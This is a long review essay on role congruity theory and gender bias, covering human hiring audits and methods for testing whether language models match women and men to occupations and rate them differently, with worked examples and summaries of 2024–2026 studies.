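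Role congruity theory can explain why only one of the biases faded. Americans came to see women as equally competent, and people's picture of leaders became less masculine, so women should have seemed less mismatched with many jobs. The belief that men are less communal did not weaken, and if anything grew stronger. Another possible reason, suggested by Galos and Coppock, is that employers have tried harder to bring women into male-dominated fields than men into female-dominated ones. The audit results fit both explanations, so they cannot distinguish between them.

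Labour markets and employment laws differ between countries, so Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, looked only at the United States. They pooled 37 audits covering 243,202 applications and found no significant gender gap in callbacks overall. A larger share of women in an occupation again predicted more callbacks for women, but the occupation's pay, prestige and skill level did not.

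In Park and Oh's estimates for single occupations, men applying for nursing jobs received about 47 callbacks for every 100 that women received. Employers also clearly preferred women in administrative, customer service and retail jobs. They seemed to prefer men as engineers and lawyers, but the estimates were so uncertain that employers may have had no preference, and no other occupation showed a clear preference for men. The American evidence is therefore firmer on bias against men in women's jobs than on the bias against women that the theory was built to explain.

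Galos and Coppock argue that the gradient is not even-handed, although each sex loses somewhere, because the occupations favouring men tend to pay more. They could not get the wage data needed to test whether women fare worse as pay rises. Park and Oh had wages for the American jobs and found no significant relationship between pay and how women fared. The objection still holds, because a bias that follows gender composition will steer women away from well-paid work wherever men hold most of it.

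The American result differed by race. Park and Oh found that White women received more callbacks than White men in female-dominated jobs, while Black women had no such advantage over Black men. A formal test confirmed that the relationship between an occupation's gender composition and the gender gap in callbacks differed between the two groups. Even so, they urge caution because they had about half as many applications from Black candidates as from White candidates, and the estimates for individual occupations were very imprecise.

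Galos and Coppock's international data show the opposite pattern, with a gradient of 9.1 points for minority applicants and 5.7 for majority applicants, though the difference could be chance. Their minority category combines groups as different as Black Americans and people of Moroccan descent in the Netherlands, so it may hide the pattern for Black women. A stereotype of "women" may also be too broad. If employers picture a Black woman differently from a White one, role congruity theory should make a separate prediction for each, and a test would need ratings of both stereotypes.

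### Could something else produce the gradient?

An audit experiment records the gender on the application and the employer's response, but not what the employer was thinking. Galos and Coppock reviewed researchers' explanations for audit results and concluded that researchers cannot use audits to distinguish between those explanations.

The gradient rules out a uniform dislike of women, since employers prefer women for jobs such as nursing. It also counts against the idea that employers simply think men are more capable, and it matches the theory's prediction about men in female-dominated jobs.

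Another possible explanation is what economists call statistical discrimination, in which an employer who knows little about an applicant relies on beliefs about the average productivity of the applicant's group. An employer who thinks that women on average make better nurses and worse mechanics would produce a positive gradient. This overlaps with role congruity theory, since a belief about the average woman is a descriptive stereotype. But role congruity theory requires the employer to compare traits, such as warmth, with the demands of the job, while statistical discrimination could rest on anything thought to affect output, including how long women usually stay in the post.

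Employers might also prefer applicants of their own sex, which researchers call homophily. If men do most of the hiring in male-dominated occupations and women do most of it in female-dominated ones, this preference would produce a gradient even if no one thought about traits. Or employers may be wary of unusual hires. A garage owner who has only employed men may pass over a woman because she would be the first, whatever he thinks women are like.

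Galos and Coppock use "pro-status quo forces" to mean anything that reproduces an occupation's existing gender mix. They do not claim that the mix causes the bias, and the same forces may have created both. Social role theory adds another difficulty, because it holds that people learn what women are like partly from the jobs they see women do. Gender composition and perceived match should therefore rise together even if role congruity theory is entirely correct.

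Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying cases where they predict different results. Suppose two hospitals advertise for the same kind of doctor, one stressing quick decisions under pressure and the other patience with anxious families. The share of women in the occupation is the same for both. If employers compare traits, women should do relatively better at the second hospital, but if employers only favour the sex that usually does the job, the advertisement should make no difference. This would be a field version of Koenig's experiment with job descriptions. Her results were weak, so the field version might not support the theory.

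### What happens after the callback?

Audits use fictitious applicants, who cannot attend interviews, so they cover only the first stage of hiring. Most audits have tested junior jobs, and most took place in North America and Europe after 2005. Park and Oh note that the few studies to follow applicants as far as a job offer found more discrimination than callbacks alone show. Galos and Coppock expect that women also face bias when they seek promotion into ranks held mainly by men, but acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence for this.

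This limit matters most for prescriptive prejudice, because an employer reading a CV has not seen the applicant give orders or interrupt a meeting, and so has little behaviour to disapprove of. An audit could not have detected what happened to Ann Hopkins, whose colleagues had watched her work for years. On people who already lead, Koenig and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of experiments that varied only the leader's sex. Men rated the female leaders lower than the male leaders, but women did not.

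The stereotype of women as uncommunal may also matter more at this later stage. In *Behind Closed Doors*, Ashley Martin and Francis Flynn (2026) argue that one person can see a woman as both kind and conniving by expecting her to be kind in public and conniving in private. Colleagues might accept her help in a meeting as sincere yet suspect her of spreading rumours afterwards. Martin and Flynn cite analyses of billions of words of text in which words such as "vindictive" and "ruthless" were more closely linked to women than to men.

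If they are right, the usual ratings of communion measure only half of what people believe. A woman might seem a perfect match for a job that calls for warmth and still lose a promotion because colleagues do not trust her. The preference for women in nursing suggests that the more favorable stereotype matters more at the callback stage, when an employer has little reason to wonder how an applicant behaves in private.

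Martin and Flynn's account of how the two beliefs coexist is a theoretical proposal that could become too flexible. If researchers may attribute any praise of a woman to her public behaviour and any distrust to her supposed private behaviour, no rating could count against it. Researchers could test it fairly by asking the same people to predict how a particular woman and a comparable man would act when observed and when alone. If Martin and Flynn are right, people should expect the woman to be more communal than the man in public and less so in private.

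## How can a theory about people predict what a model says?

Role congruity theory is about how people judge one another. Researchers can apply it to a language model by assuming that a model trained on people's writing will produce similar judgements. They don't need to settle whether the model has beliefs.

### From human writing to model output

A theory about people's stereotypes may also predict what a model says, because people with stereotypes wrote much of the training text, and they wrote it about a world in which women and men hold different jobs. Even if no writer had been prejudiced, the text would mention far more female nurses than male ones.

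The stereotype can be faint in human writing, though. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) reports that 79.5 per cent of the language in students' reviews of male professors was agentic, compared with 78.8 per cent for female professors. The share was about 4 percentage points higher for men in biology and 1.5 points higher for women in computer science.

A model's output could match the theory's predictions for two reasons. The model might repeat judgements in its training text, such as complaints about bossy women, or it might combine what that text implied about women with what it implied about a job. Only the second process would produce the predicted bias for a job that the text never mentioned, so a researcher could test for it by inventing a job.

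Some parts of the theory do not apply to models, such as men's interest in keeping leadership posts. Post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to give answers that people prefer, may also weaken or reverse what the model learned from its original training text.

### Turning the theory into a test

A researcher can derive and test a prediction in five steps:

1. Choose roles, or pieces of advice, that differ in how much agency and communion they involve.
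2. Score each one before looking at any output, using human ratings of agency and communion or, failing that, the occupation's gender composition.
3. Write prompts that are identical except for the gender cue.
4. Run each prompt many times and record the output.
5. Calculate the difference between the outputs for women and men in each role, and test whether it follows the scores.

The last step amounts to fitting a line:

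women's result − men's result = a + b × (communion score − agency score)

Role congruity theory predicts that b is positive, meaning that women do better relative to men as a role becomes more communal. The theory does not predict the constant a, which measures any general favour towards women or men.

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote 40 job advertisements, half in agentic language and half in communal language, and gave them to six small models that anyone can download. Each model played a recruitment agent and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. The prompt gave only the candidate's gender as background.

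| Average recommendation | Woman | Man | Woman minus man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic advertisement | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Communal advertisement | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |

The gap changed sign, as the theory predicts, moving 0.55 points in women's favour. Women's scores rose by 0.82 points, but men's scores rose too, so part of the women's rise had nothing to do with gender. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the women's rise was statistically significant and the men's was not. The theory predicts that the two rises differ, which these separate results don't establish. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also note that such bare profiles probably exaggerate the effect of gender.

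When the output is a piece of writing, the researcher has to score that as well. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories, changing only whether the listener was a daughter or a son, and counted words from published lists of agentic and communal terms. Agentic words appeared 32.14 times per 1,000 words in stories for daughters and 34.88 times in stories for sons. The ratio of the sons' rate to the daughters' rate is 1.085, and its natural logarithm is 0.08. Communal words appeared 49.33 times per 1,000 words for daughters and 46.00 times for sons, which gives a logarithm of −0.07. The logarithm is positive when the words are more frequent in stories for sons and negative when they are more frequent in stories for daughters.

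Scoring communal and agentic language separately shows a difference between two models that a combined score would hide. In stories from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, communal language was rarer for sons but agentic language hardly changed. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, showed the reverse.

### Working out an odds ratio

Many studies instead make a model choose between two terms. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) played recordings to audio language models and asked which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", better described the speaker.

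Suppose a model answers "lawyer" for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The odds of "lawyer" are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 for men and 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 for women. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, whose natural logarithm is 0.81. If the numbers were swapped, the odds ratio would be 0.44 and its logarithm −0.81. The main reason for using logarithms is that biases of equal size in opposite directions get scores of equal size and opposite sign.

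Although the odds ratio is 2.25, men are only 1.5 times as likely as women to get the answer "lawyer". Different percentages can give the same odds ratio. If the answer were "lawyer" for 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women, the odds would be 9 and 4, and the odds ratio would still be 2.25, but the gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 20.

To test role congruity theory, a researcher needs to check whether the odds ratios for many roles follow the roles' scores. A single odds ratio is not enough because it covers only one pair of jobs.

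### Association, evaluation and advice

Researchers apply this procedure to three kinds of output that studies of "gender bias" often fail to distinguish. In association, a model links a person to a role or trait, as when it identifies which of two people is the nurse. In evaluation, it rates a person, as when it scores a job applicant. In advice, it recommends what a person should do, as when a user asks which benefits to negotiate for.

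The theory's claim about prejudice concerns how people are rated, so testing it requires asking a model to evaluate people. A model that makes the nurse in a story a woman hasn't rated anyone, but its output is still relevant because it can show a gender stereotype, and the theory predicts prejudice when such a stereotype clashes with a role. If a model's output linked agency equally with women and men, the theory would give no reason to expect a bias against women as leaders.

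Advice also tests the content of stereotypes and can reveal prescriptive ones. When Thomas Beyer told Ann Hopkins to dress more femininely, he was advising her rather than rating her work. But advice can also differ for the more innocent reason that the adviser is guessing what the person wants.

The same models can give very different results on the three outputs. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played recordings of women and men reading the same sentences to 12 audio language models. The models wrote a story about an imaginary person for the speaker, suggested hobbies, and assessed the speaker as a job candidate. The researchers scored the difference between answers for female and male voices from 0 (identical distributions) to 100 (no overlap). The average score was 12.1 for stories and 14.0 for hobbies, but only 1.9 for the job assessment.

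The low score for the job assessment does not show that the models were fair, because most of them rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay. The scale also does not distinguish answers that follow the stereotype from answers that defy it, so either kind could produce a high score. Lin and colleagues had to read the answers to find that they were mostly stereotyped, with more female nurses and more male mechanics.

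Models' evaluations can run against the stereotype. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models playing a hiring manager were 14.46 per cent more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models with the statement that male managers tend to be more effective than female managers, and with the reverse statement. All ten leaned towards female managers, whereas role congruity theory predicts a preference for men in leadership roles. A study that averaged such evaluations with stereotyped stories could find little bias overall and miss both patterns.

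Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment is harder to classify. A model asked how strongly it would recommend a job *to* a candidate could give a low score as an evaluation, because she seems likely to do the job badly, or as advice, because she seems likely to dislike it. Asking how well the candidate would perform would test prejudice more clearly.

### Rival predictors

A stereotyped result often fits several explanations, so a good test needs a case where they disagree.

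| Rival predictor | What it predicts | What would favour role congruity instead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics | Output follows the share of women in each occupation | Rewording an advertisement changes the gender gap though the occupation is the same |
| Word co-occurrence | Output follows how often a job's words appear near words for women or men | The gap follows the traits needed in an invented job, described in words that lean towards neither sex |
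| Occupational status | Men do better in high-status roles, whatever traits they call for | Women do better in high-status communal roles and men in low-status agentic ones |
| Expected user approval | Output follows what the user would probably welcome | The gap remains when an employer is asking, or when the user has stated other preferences |
| Training against bias | Women do as well as men, or better, by a similar margin in every role | Women do worse relative to men in agentic roles, and assertive women pay a penalty that assertive men do not |

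Researchers often use labour statistics to choose or score occupations by gender composition. Holtermann and colleagues picked their pairs of occupations this way, and Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, called an occupation female-stereotyped if women held more than 60 per cent of its jobs. If a model's output follows these scores, it may only be reproducing the gender composition of the workforce. Holtermann and colleagues also used pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional", for which no labour statistics exist.

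Kitahara and Yamaguchi came closer to separating the two explanations by removing the job titles. Communal wording still raised women's scores by 0.69 points and men's by 0.28. This favours the trait explanation over the headcount one, although a description can reveal the occupation without its title.

Labour statistics may also be a poor guide to what models produce. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared the occupations that models gave to invented characters with world employment and with how often books mention each kind of work. The characters' occupations differed substantially from real employment, and the paper attributes this to what people choose to write about. The comparison did not concern gender, but a model could learn a distorted picture of women's work in the same way.

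Word co-occurrence is the rival explanation hardest to separate from role congruity, because a model would also learn the stereotypes from co-occurring words. The two explanations differ where words carry a gender association that has nothing to do with roles. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) measured the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models. More abstract terms were more closely associated with men. The average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was weak (−0.17), but the pattern appeared in every model and remained when they excluded nouns for people.

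Guilbeault and Desikan ask whether stereotypes about jobs are by-products of the roles people hold, as social role theory suggests, or extensions of a broader link between men and abstraction. A researcher could compare the two explanations using a job that is both abstract and communal, such as drafting ethical principles for the care of dying patients. Role congruity theory predicts a preference for a woman in this job, while the link between men and abstraction predicts a preference for a man.

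Status and agency tend to rise together, so a model that favoured men as chief executives would fit either a status account or a role congruity account. Comparing a paediatrician with a nightclub bouncer would help separate the two, because the paediatrician has the higher status but the more communal job. Some evidence already counts against a simple status account. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between pairs of job candidates in 177 occupations. In post-trained models, women's advantage was larger in higher-paid occupations.

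Expected user approval is a rival explanation that applies mainly to advice, because the person receiving the answer is also the person it is about. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found that advice on job negotiations followed the traditional roles of breadwinner and caregiver. They suggest that the models may be tuned to what a woman or a man would probably approve of, but say that their study design cannot establish this. They also consider whether the models are accurately predicting that women, on average, care more about flexible work. They argue that even then, applying an average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination.

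A follow-up could have both male and female users say that they want shares in the company and have no interest in flexible hours. If the gender difference disappeared, the models had probably been inferring preferences from gender. If women still received more advice about flexible hours than men, a prescriptive stereotype would be a better explanation.

Developers may train models to avoid disadvantaging women, which could hide a role effect without removing it. If 0.2 points were added to every woman's score in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment, women would outscore men for both kinds of advertisement, by 0.07 and 0.62 points. The gap would no longer change sign, but it would still differ by 0.55 points between the two kinds. A change of sign is therefore good evidence for the theory, but its absence is weak evidence against it.

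Wang and colleagues tested some models both before and after post-training. Across these matched pairs, post-training increased women's advantage about fivefold. The table gives women's estimated advantage in the odds of selection for an occupation of average pay and size, calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Models | Most male-dominated occupation | Most female-dominated occupation |
|---|---|---|
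| Before post-training | −0.1% | +5.3% |
| After post-training | +10.6% | +14.9% |

Before post-training there was a small but statistically significant gender gradient. Afterwards women had an advantage everywhere, and the remaining gradient could be due to chance. However, a comparison of matched pairs found no significant change in the gradient, so these results don't establish that post-training removed it. The clearest effect was a shift in women's favor across the whole range. Post-training also teaches much besides avoiding bias, and these results don't identify which part of it was responsible.

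Models may favour women in general for other reasons. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) gave four models 11,270 accounts of personal conflicts and varied the gender of the people in them. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds of a model blaming the narrator by 9 to 52 per cent, and making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. People show the women-are-wonderful effect too, so models could have learned it from their original training text as well as from post-training.

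The prescriptive form of prejudice allows a sharper test. A researcher could ask a model to rate a manager who interrupts colleagues and gives blunt orders, and another who consults and encourages them, presenting each description once with a woman's name and once with a man's. Role congruity theory predicts that the blunt woman will score lower than the blunt man on likeability, even if the model rates them equally competent. Neither labour statistics nor a general preference for women would produce that penalty. Word co-occurrence might, if "bossy" often describes forceful women in the training text, so the researcher would still need to vary the wording.

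### How AI researchers use the theory

Kitahara and Yamaguchi come closest to deriving a prediction. They describe role congruity theory before their experiment and then vary the language that should create the mismatch. But they ask only whether scores differ, without predicting a direction. They scored the advertisements against lists of agentic and communal words and did not measure how the models described women and men, so they assumed the match between group and role. They turn to other ideas, including a theory about psychological distance, to explain why the bias nearly vanished when the models played job seekers.

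Hossain and colleagues cite Eagly and Karau in their introduction, but only for the content of gender stereotypes. Their hypotheses are about whether a biased writing assistant affects what students write, a question that role congruity theory does not address.

Other researchers bring in the theory after seeing their results. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write persuasive messages to women and men. The models used more communal language when writing to women and more agentic language when writing to men. Pauli and colleagues say their 19 categories of language did not come from any single theory, and they later cite Eagly and Karau among several works that fit the pattern they found. Lin and colleagues likewise cite a chapter on social role theory by Eagly and Wendy Wood when they note that their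 results match known stereotypes.

A citation of this kind points out a resemblance but adds little support for the theory, since most of the rival predictors would also lead us to expect communal messages for women. None of these results could have counted against role congruity theory, because nobody had used it to make a prediction.

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) uses the theory differently, to explain how people judge an AI manager that appears female or male. The perceivers in this study are human, as Eagly and Karau intended, so its results cannot show whether a model's own output follows the theory.

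Born and colleagues ran the most careful test of a role-based prediction. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had 500 Americans rate 25 employment terms, such as parental leave and company shares, by how closely each was associated with caregivers or breadwinners. They then compared those ratings with the priorities that the models gave to women and men. Social role theory would have predicted the same pattern, but they cite neither it nor role congruity theory, and their reference list includes nothing by Eagly. Searching for papers that name social role theory would therefore miss some of the best evidence about it.

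## Do language models match women and men to different occupations?

Language models associate occupations with women or men much as people do. But when researchers ask models to screen job applicants, most models slightly favour women. Both findings can fit role congruity theory, because an average over many jobs can hide a tendency to favour women more for jobs associated with women than for jobs associated with men.

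### Word vectors and pronouns

Researchers began measuring these associations before today's chatbots existed, using word vectors. A word's vector is a list of numbers that software computes from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the words have little in common.

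In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published a test that turns these similarities into a measure of stereotyping. Each word gets a gender score:

gender score = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.30 to words such as "he" and "son", and 0.20 to words such as "she" and "daughter". Its score is the difference, 0.10. If the averages for "nurse" are 0.18 and 0.33, its score is −0.15. To compare two groups of words, researchers subtract one group's average score from the other's and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recount that Caliskan and colleagues found male names closer to career words and female names closer to family words. In 2018 Garg and colleagues measured how close job titles were to words for women and men. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets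 the Callback?*, count this study among the early demonstrations of occupational stereotypes in word vectors.

Researchers still use this method. Kitahara and Yamaguchi applied it to their own 40 job advertisements, using two recent models that turn whole passages into vectors. The agentic advertisements were closer to male words than the communal ones were, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45 on a measure that cannot exceed 2 when the two groups are the same size. But different models had rated the candidates, so this result cannot explain the ratings. Vectors also record only that words appear in similar contexts, so a researcher cannot use them to distinguish a text claiming that women make good nurses from one reporting that most nurses are women.

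In a 2023 pronoun test, Kotek and colleagues gave language models sentences containing two occupations and one pronoun. An invented example is "The architect phoned the florist because she was running late." The grammar doesn't settle who was late, so it can't explain a consistent preference for the florist. Kotek and colleagues used fifteen sentence patterns, each in four versions that changed the positions of the occupations and the pronouns. According to Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, the models disproportionately chose the occupation that fitted the stereotype.

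Researchers can also name the occupation and see which pronoun a model writes. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports such a test of 22 models, using the share of women employed in each occupation to class it as female-oriented or male-oriented. Almost all the models overused "she" for the female-oriented jobs and "he" for the male-oriented ones. For female-oriented jobs, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote "she" in over 45 per cent of completions and "he" in under 4 per cent.

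Those models are now old, and a newer one showed much less gender difference in a longer piece of writing. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write references for applicants to train in orthopaedic surgery, using 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns. The letters for women and men did not differ in length or on broad measures of language, though there were small differences in wording. A 2023 study had found that models used warmer and less achievement-oriented language in letters for women. Part of the improvement may be real, but 30 pairs are too few to reveal a subtle difference. The prompt for a reference also describes the applicant, so the model has to invent less than it does when given only a job title.

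### Matching faces to jobs

Models that take in images as well as text can respond to a person's gender even when no one states it. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) showed seven such models photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter, and asked which of two jobs the person did. Nineteen of the pairs set a job stereotyped as male against one stereotyped as female, such as doctor and nurse. On average, a model's answers for women and men differed significantly in 93.2 per cent of these pairs, and every significant difference followed the stereotype.

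The direction of this result is very consistent, but the result is weaker evidence about the size of the difference, because with 924 images even a small difference can be statistically significant. Gulati and colleagues also gave the models no neutral option, reasoning that neutral answers would make bias harder to measure. This forced a guess even from a model that would normally decline to guess a stranger's job. The result also fits an explanation based on status as well as it fits role congruity theory, because doctors have higher status than nurses.

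*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) describes a similar test that did allow the answer "unsure". The researchers gave 22 models 5,000 images, after removing any that revealed the person's job, and asked about 40 occupations, as well as personality traits and skills such as working under pressure. The models answered "unsure" only 9 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the model family. Some of them reproduced the gender imbalances of real occupations.

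The same models attributed most of the skills to women more than to men, and linked men with words such as "arrogant" and "stubborn". They tended to describe women more favourably, but some still matched women and men to stereotyped jobs. Eagly and Karau proposed role congruity theory to explain this combination in people.

### Do models exaggerate the real workforce?

If women hold 70 per cent of the jobs in an occupation, a model that makes 70 per cent of its characters in that occupation women matches the workforce. At 95 per cent, its output would overstate women's majority, and at 40 per cent, it would show women as a minority.

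Most tests of association cannot distinguish these cases. When researchers sort jobs into "female" and "male", they discard the actual share of women in each job. Forced-choice results also can't be compared directly with labour statistics. Gulati and colleagues measured how often a model calls a woman a nurse rather than a doctor, whereas labour statistics record what percentage of nurses are women. Converting one percentage into the other requires knowing how common each job is.

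The pronoun results give a rough indication that the models exaggerate women's share of female-oriented jobs. When the three models named above wrote either "she" or "he" for such a job, each wrote "she" at least 91 per cent of the time. That would match women's actual share only if they held, on average, more than nine in ten of those jobs. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* describes "she" as over-generated, which suggests that women held a smaller share.

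Age offers a firmer comparison because it can be checked against US census data, which show no systematic age difference between working women and working men. But Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found women portrayed as younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. They found the same link in the text that models learn from. They also scored 3,495 occupations and other social categories by how strongly GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, associated each one with men and with older age. The two scores had a correlation of .87, so the categories the model associated more with men also tended to be the ones it associated more with older age.

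In production and service industries, women were older than men on average in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, but Google Images showed men as older. The distortion was greater for occupations with higher status and pay, although the correlations were weak (around .1).

Guilbeault and colleagues then asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half with female names and half with male names. The prompts gave no age or work history. For the same occupation, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When the researchers let the model choose the applicant's name and gender, the men were still older, by 1.3 years.

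When the same model scored the résumés out of 100, it rated older applicants higher. Each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, a small difference that adds up to 1.2 points over thirty years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored above young men. Guilbeault and colleagues warn that employers following such scores could hire women into junior posts and keep senior ones for older men.

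This would resemble the barrier that Eagly and Karau described, except that the model filled in missing facts about a woman, which then counted against her, rather than comparing her traits with a job's demands. An audit that gives women and men identical résumés cannot detect this, because the researcher has already supplied the facts.

The distortion can also influence people. In an experiment with 459 Americans, Guilbeault and colleagues had some participants search Google for pictures of people in various occupations and then estimate the average age of people in each occupation. Those who chose a picture of a woman estimated an age 5.46 years lower than those who chose a picture of a man for the same occupation.

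### When a model screens applicants

Researchers audit language models with invented résumés, a method they first used on employers. In the best-known of these audits, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned each résumé's work experience, education and skills, along with a name that signalled gender and race.

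Women scored 0.45 points higher than men with similar résumés. The table gives each group's score relative to White men.

| Candidates | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.379 | −0.303 | 0.682 |
| White | +0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |

The gender gap was three times as large among Black candidates, mostly because the model rated Black men lower. Reporting a single figure for women obscures this difference, as it did in the human audits.

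A cut-off can magnify score differences of less than half a point. An and colleagues calculated what would happen if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 per cent of candidates. Compared with White men, White women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to be accepted, Black women 1.7 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The published version covered four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) reports that all five scored women higher.

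Gao, Jiang and Yan audited newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026). They took about 6,000 real American job postings and asked 13 models whether to call an applicant, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a woman's or a man's name. GPT-3.5, for example, answered "yes" for only the man in 1,750 pairs and for only the woman in 827. Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer don't affect the gap, so the callback rate was 1.92 percentage points higher for men (923 of 48,048 pairs).

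| Model | Women's callback rate minus men's (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +5.80 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, though Gemma's very small preference would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Human employers favoured women by an average of 1.2 points in the experiments that Galos and Coppock pooled, so most of the models' preferences are not drastically different from human behaviour.

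The tilt also appears outside the United States. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports an audit with Japanese names and résumés in which five models, on average, scored women higher than men. The average gap was 0.22 standard deviations of the within-pair differences. It was larger for GPT-4o (0.38) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.34), and not significant for Llama 3.3 70B (0.07).

Results are much less stable when a model must choose between a woman and a man. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave six fairly small open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", described as equally qualified, should get an interview. They then repeated the test with the names in the opposite order.

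| Model | Woman chosen, original order | Woman chosen, order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% |

Ministral almost never picks women in one order and almost always picks them in the other, so testing only one order would give a misleading result. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi say that most of the models tend to favour men, but in the original order three favoured men and three favoured women. *Fragile preferences* describes the same weakness in GPT-4o mini. The model chose the woman 54.8 per cent of the time, but when a woman and a man competed, it chose whoever was in its preferred position 92.8 per cent of the time. The audits by An and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues avoid this problem because the models judged one applicant at a time.

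### What an average hides

The theory predicts a gradient across occupations, so an overall tilt towards women does not contradict it. Suppose researchers test two models on three jobs and record women's advantage in percentage points.

| (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male job | +2 | −1 |
| Mixed job | +2 | +2 |
| Mostly female job | +2 | +5 |
| Average | +2 | +2 |

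Models A and B have identical averages, but only Model B fits role congruity theory. Model A gives every woman the same bonus, which the theory does not predict.

The average also depends on which jobs the researchers chose. Gao and colleagues selected entry-level postings by looking for words such as "analyst", "coordinator" and "assistant" in the title, which probably left out many manual trades. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models slightly favoured women. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports that the pattern held across 11 models, with or without interview transcripts. But the candidates were applying to be schoolteachers, and the theory predicts an advantage for women in that job because most schoolteachers are women and people think of the work as caring.

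Researchers need results for separate occupations to test the gradient, but many audits provide little information about them. An and colleagues split their 20 jobs at the median share of women and found that women scored significantly higher in both halves. This rules out a bias against women across male-dominated jobs as a whole, but not a gradient, since women's advantage could still be larger in one half than in the other. Wang and Wu (2024) found in *JobFair* that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was strongest in healthcare. This fits role congruity theory, although healthcare includes surgeons as well as nurses.

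Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi went further and matched each advertisement to a standard list of occupations. The models recommended men more often for construction jobs and women more often for personal care. To compare models with very different overall tilts, they adjusted each one's threshold so that it chose women half the time. They then calculated an index of dissimilarity, which is 0 if women and men are recommended for the same mix of occupations and 1 if they never share one:

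D = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share of women's recommendations − share of men's recommendations|

If 70 per cent of the women's recommendations are for care jobs and 30 per cent for construction, while the men's are 40 and 60 per cent, D is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The actual values of D ranged from 0.21 for Granite and Qwen to 0.38 for Gemma. Gemma had also favoured women most in the original test, so a model can strongly favour women overall and still sort women and men strongly into different occupations.

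Most of the models also recommended women for worse-paid jobs. With the same adjustment, the jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women paid about 9 per cent less than those for which it chose men, and for Ministral they paid 57 per cent less. For Llama 3, however, the jobs for which it chose women paid about 16 per cent more. Wang, Shen and Thaler's post-trained models also favoured women more in better-paid occupations, so the evidence on pay is too mixed to support a general rule.

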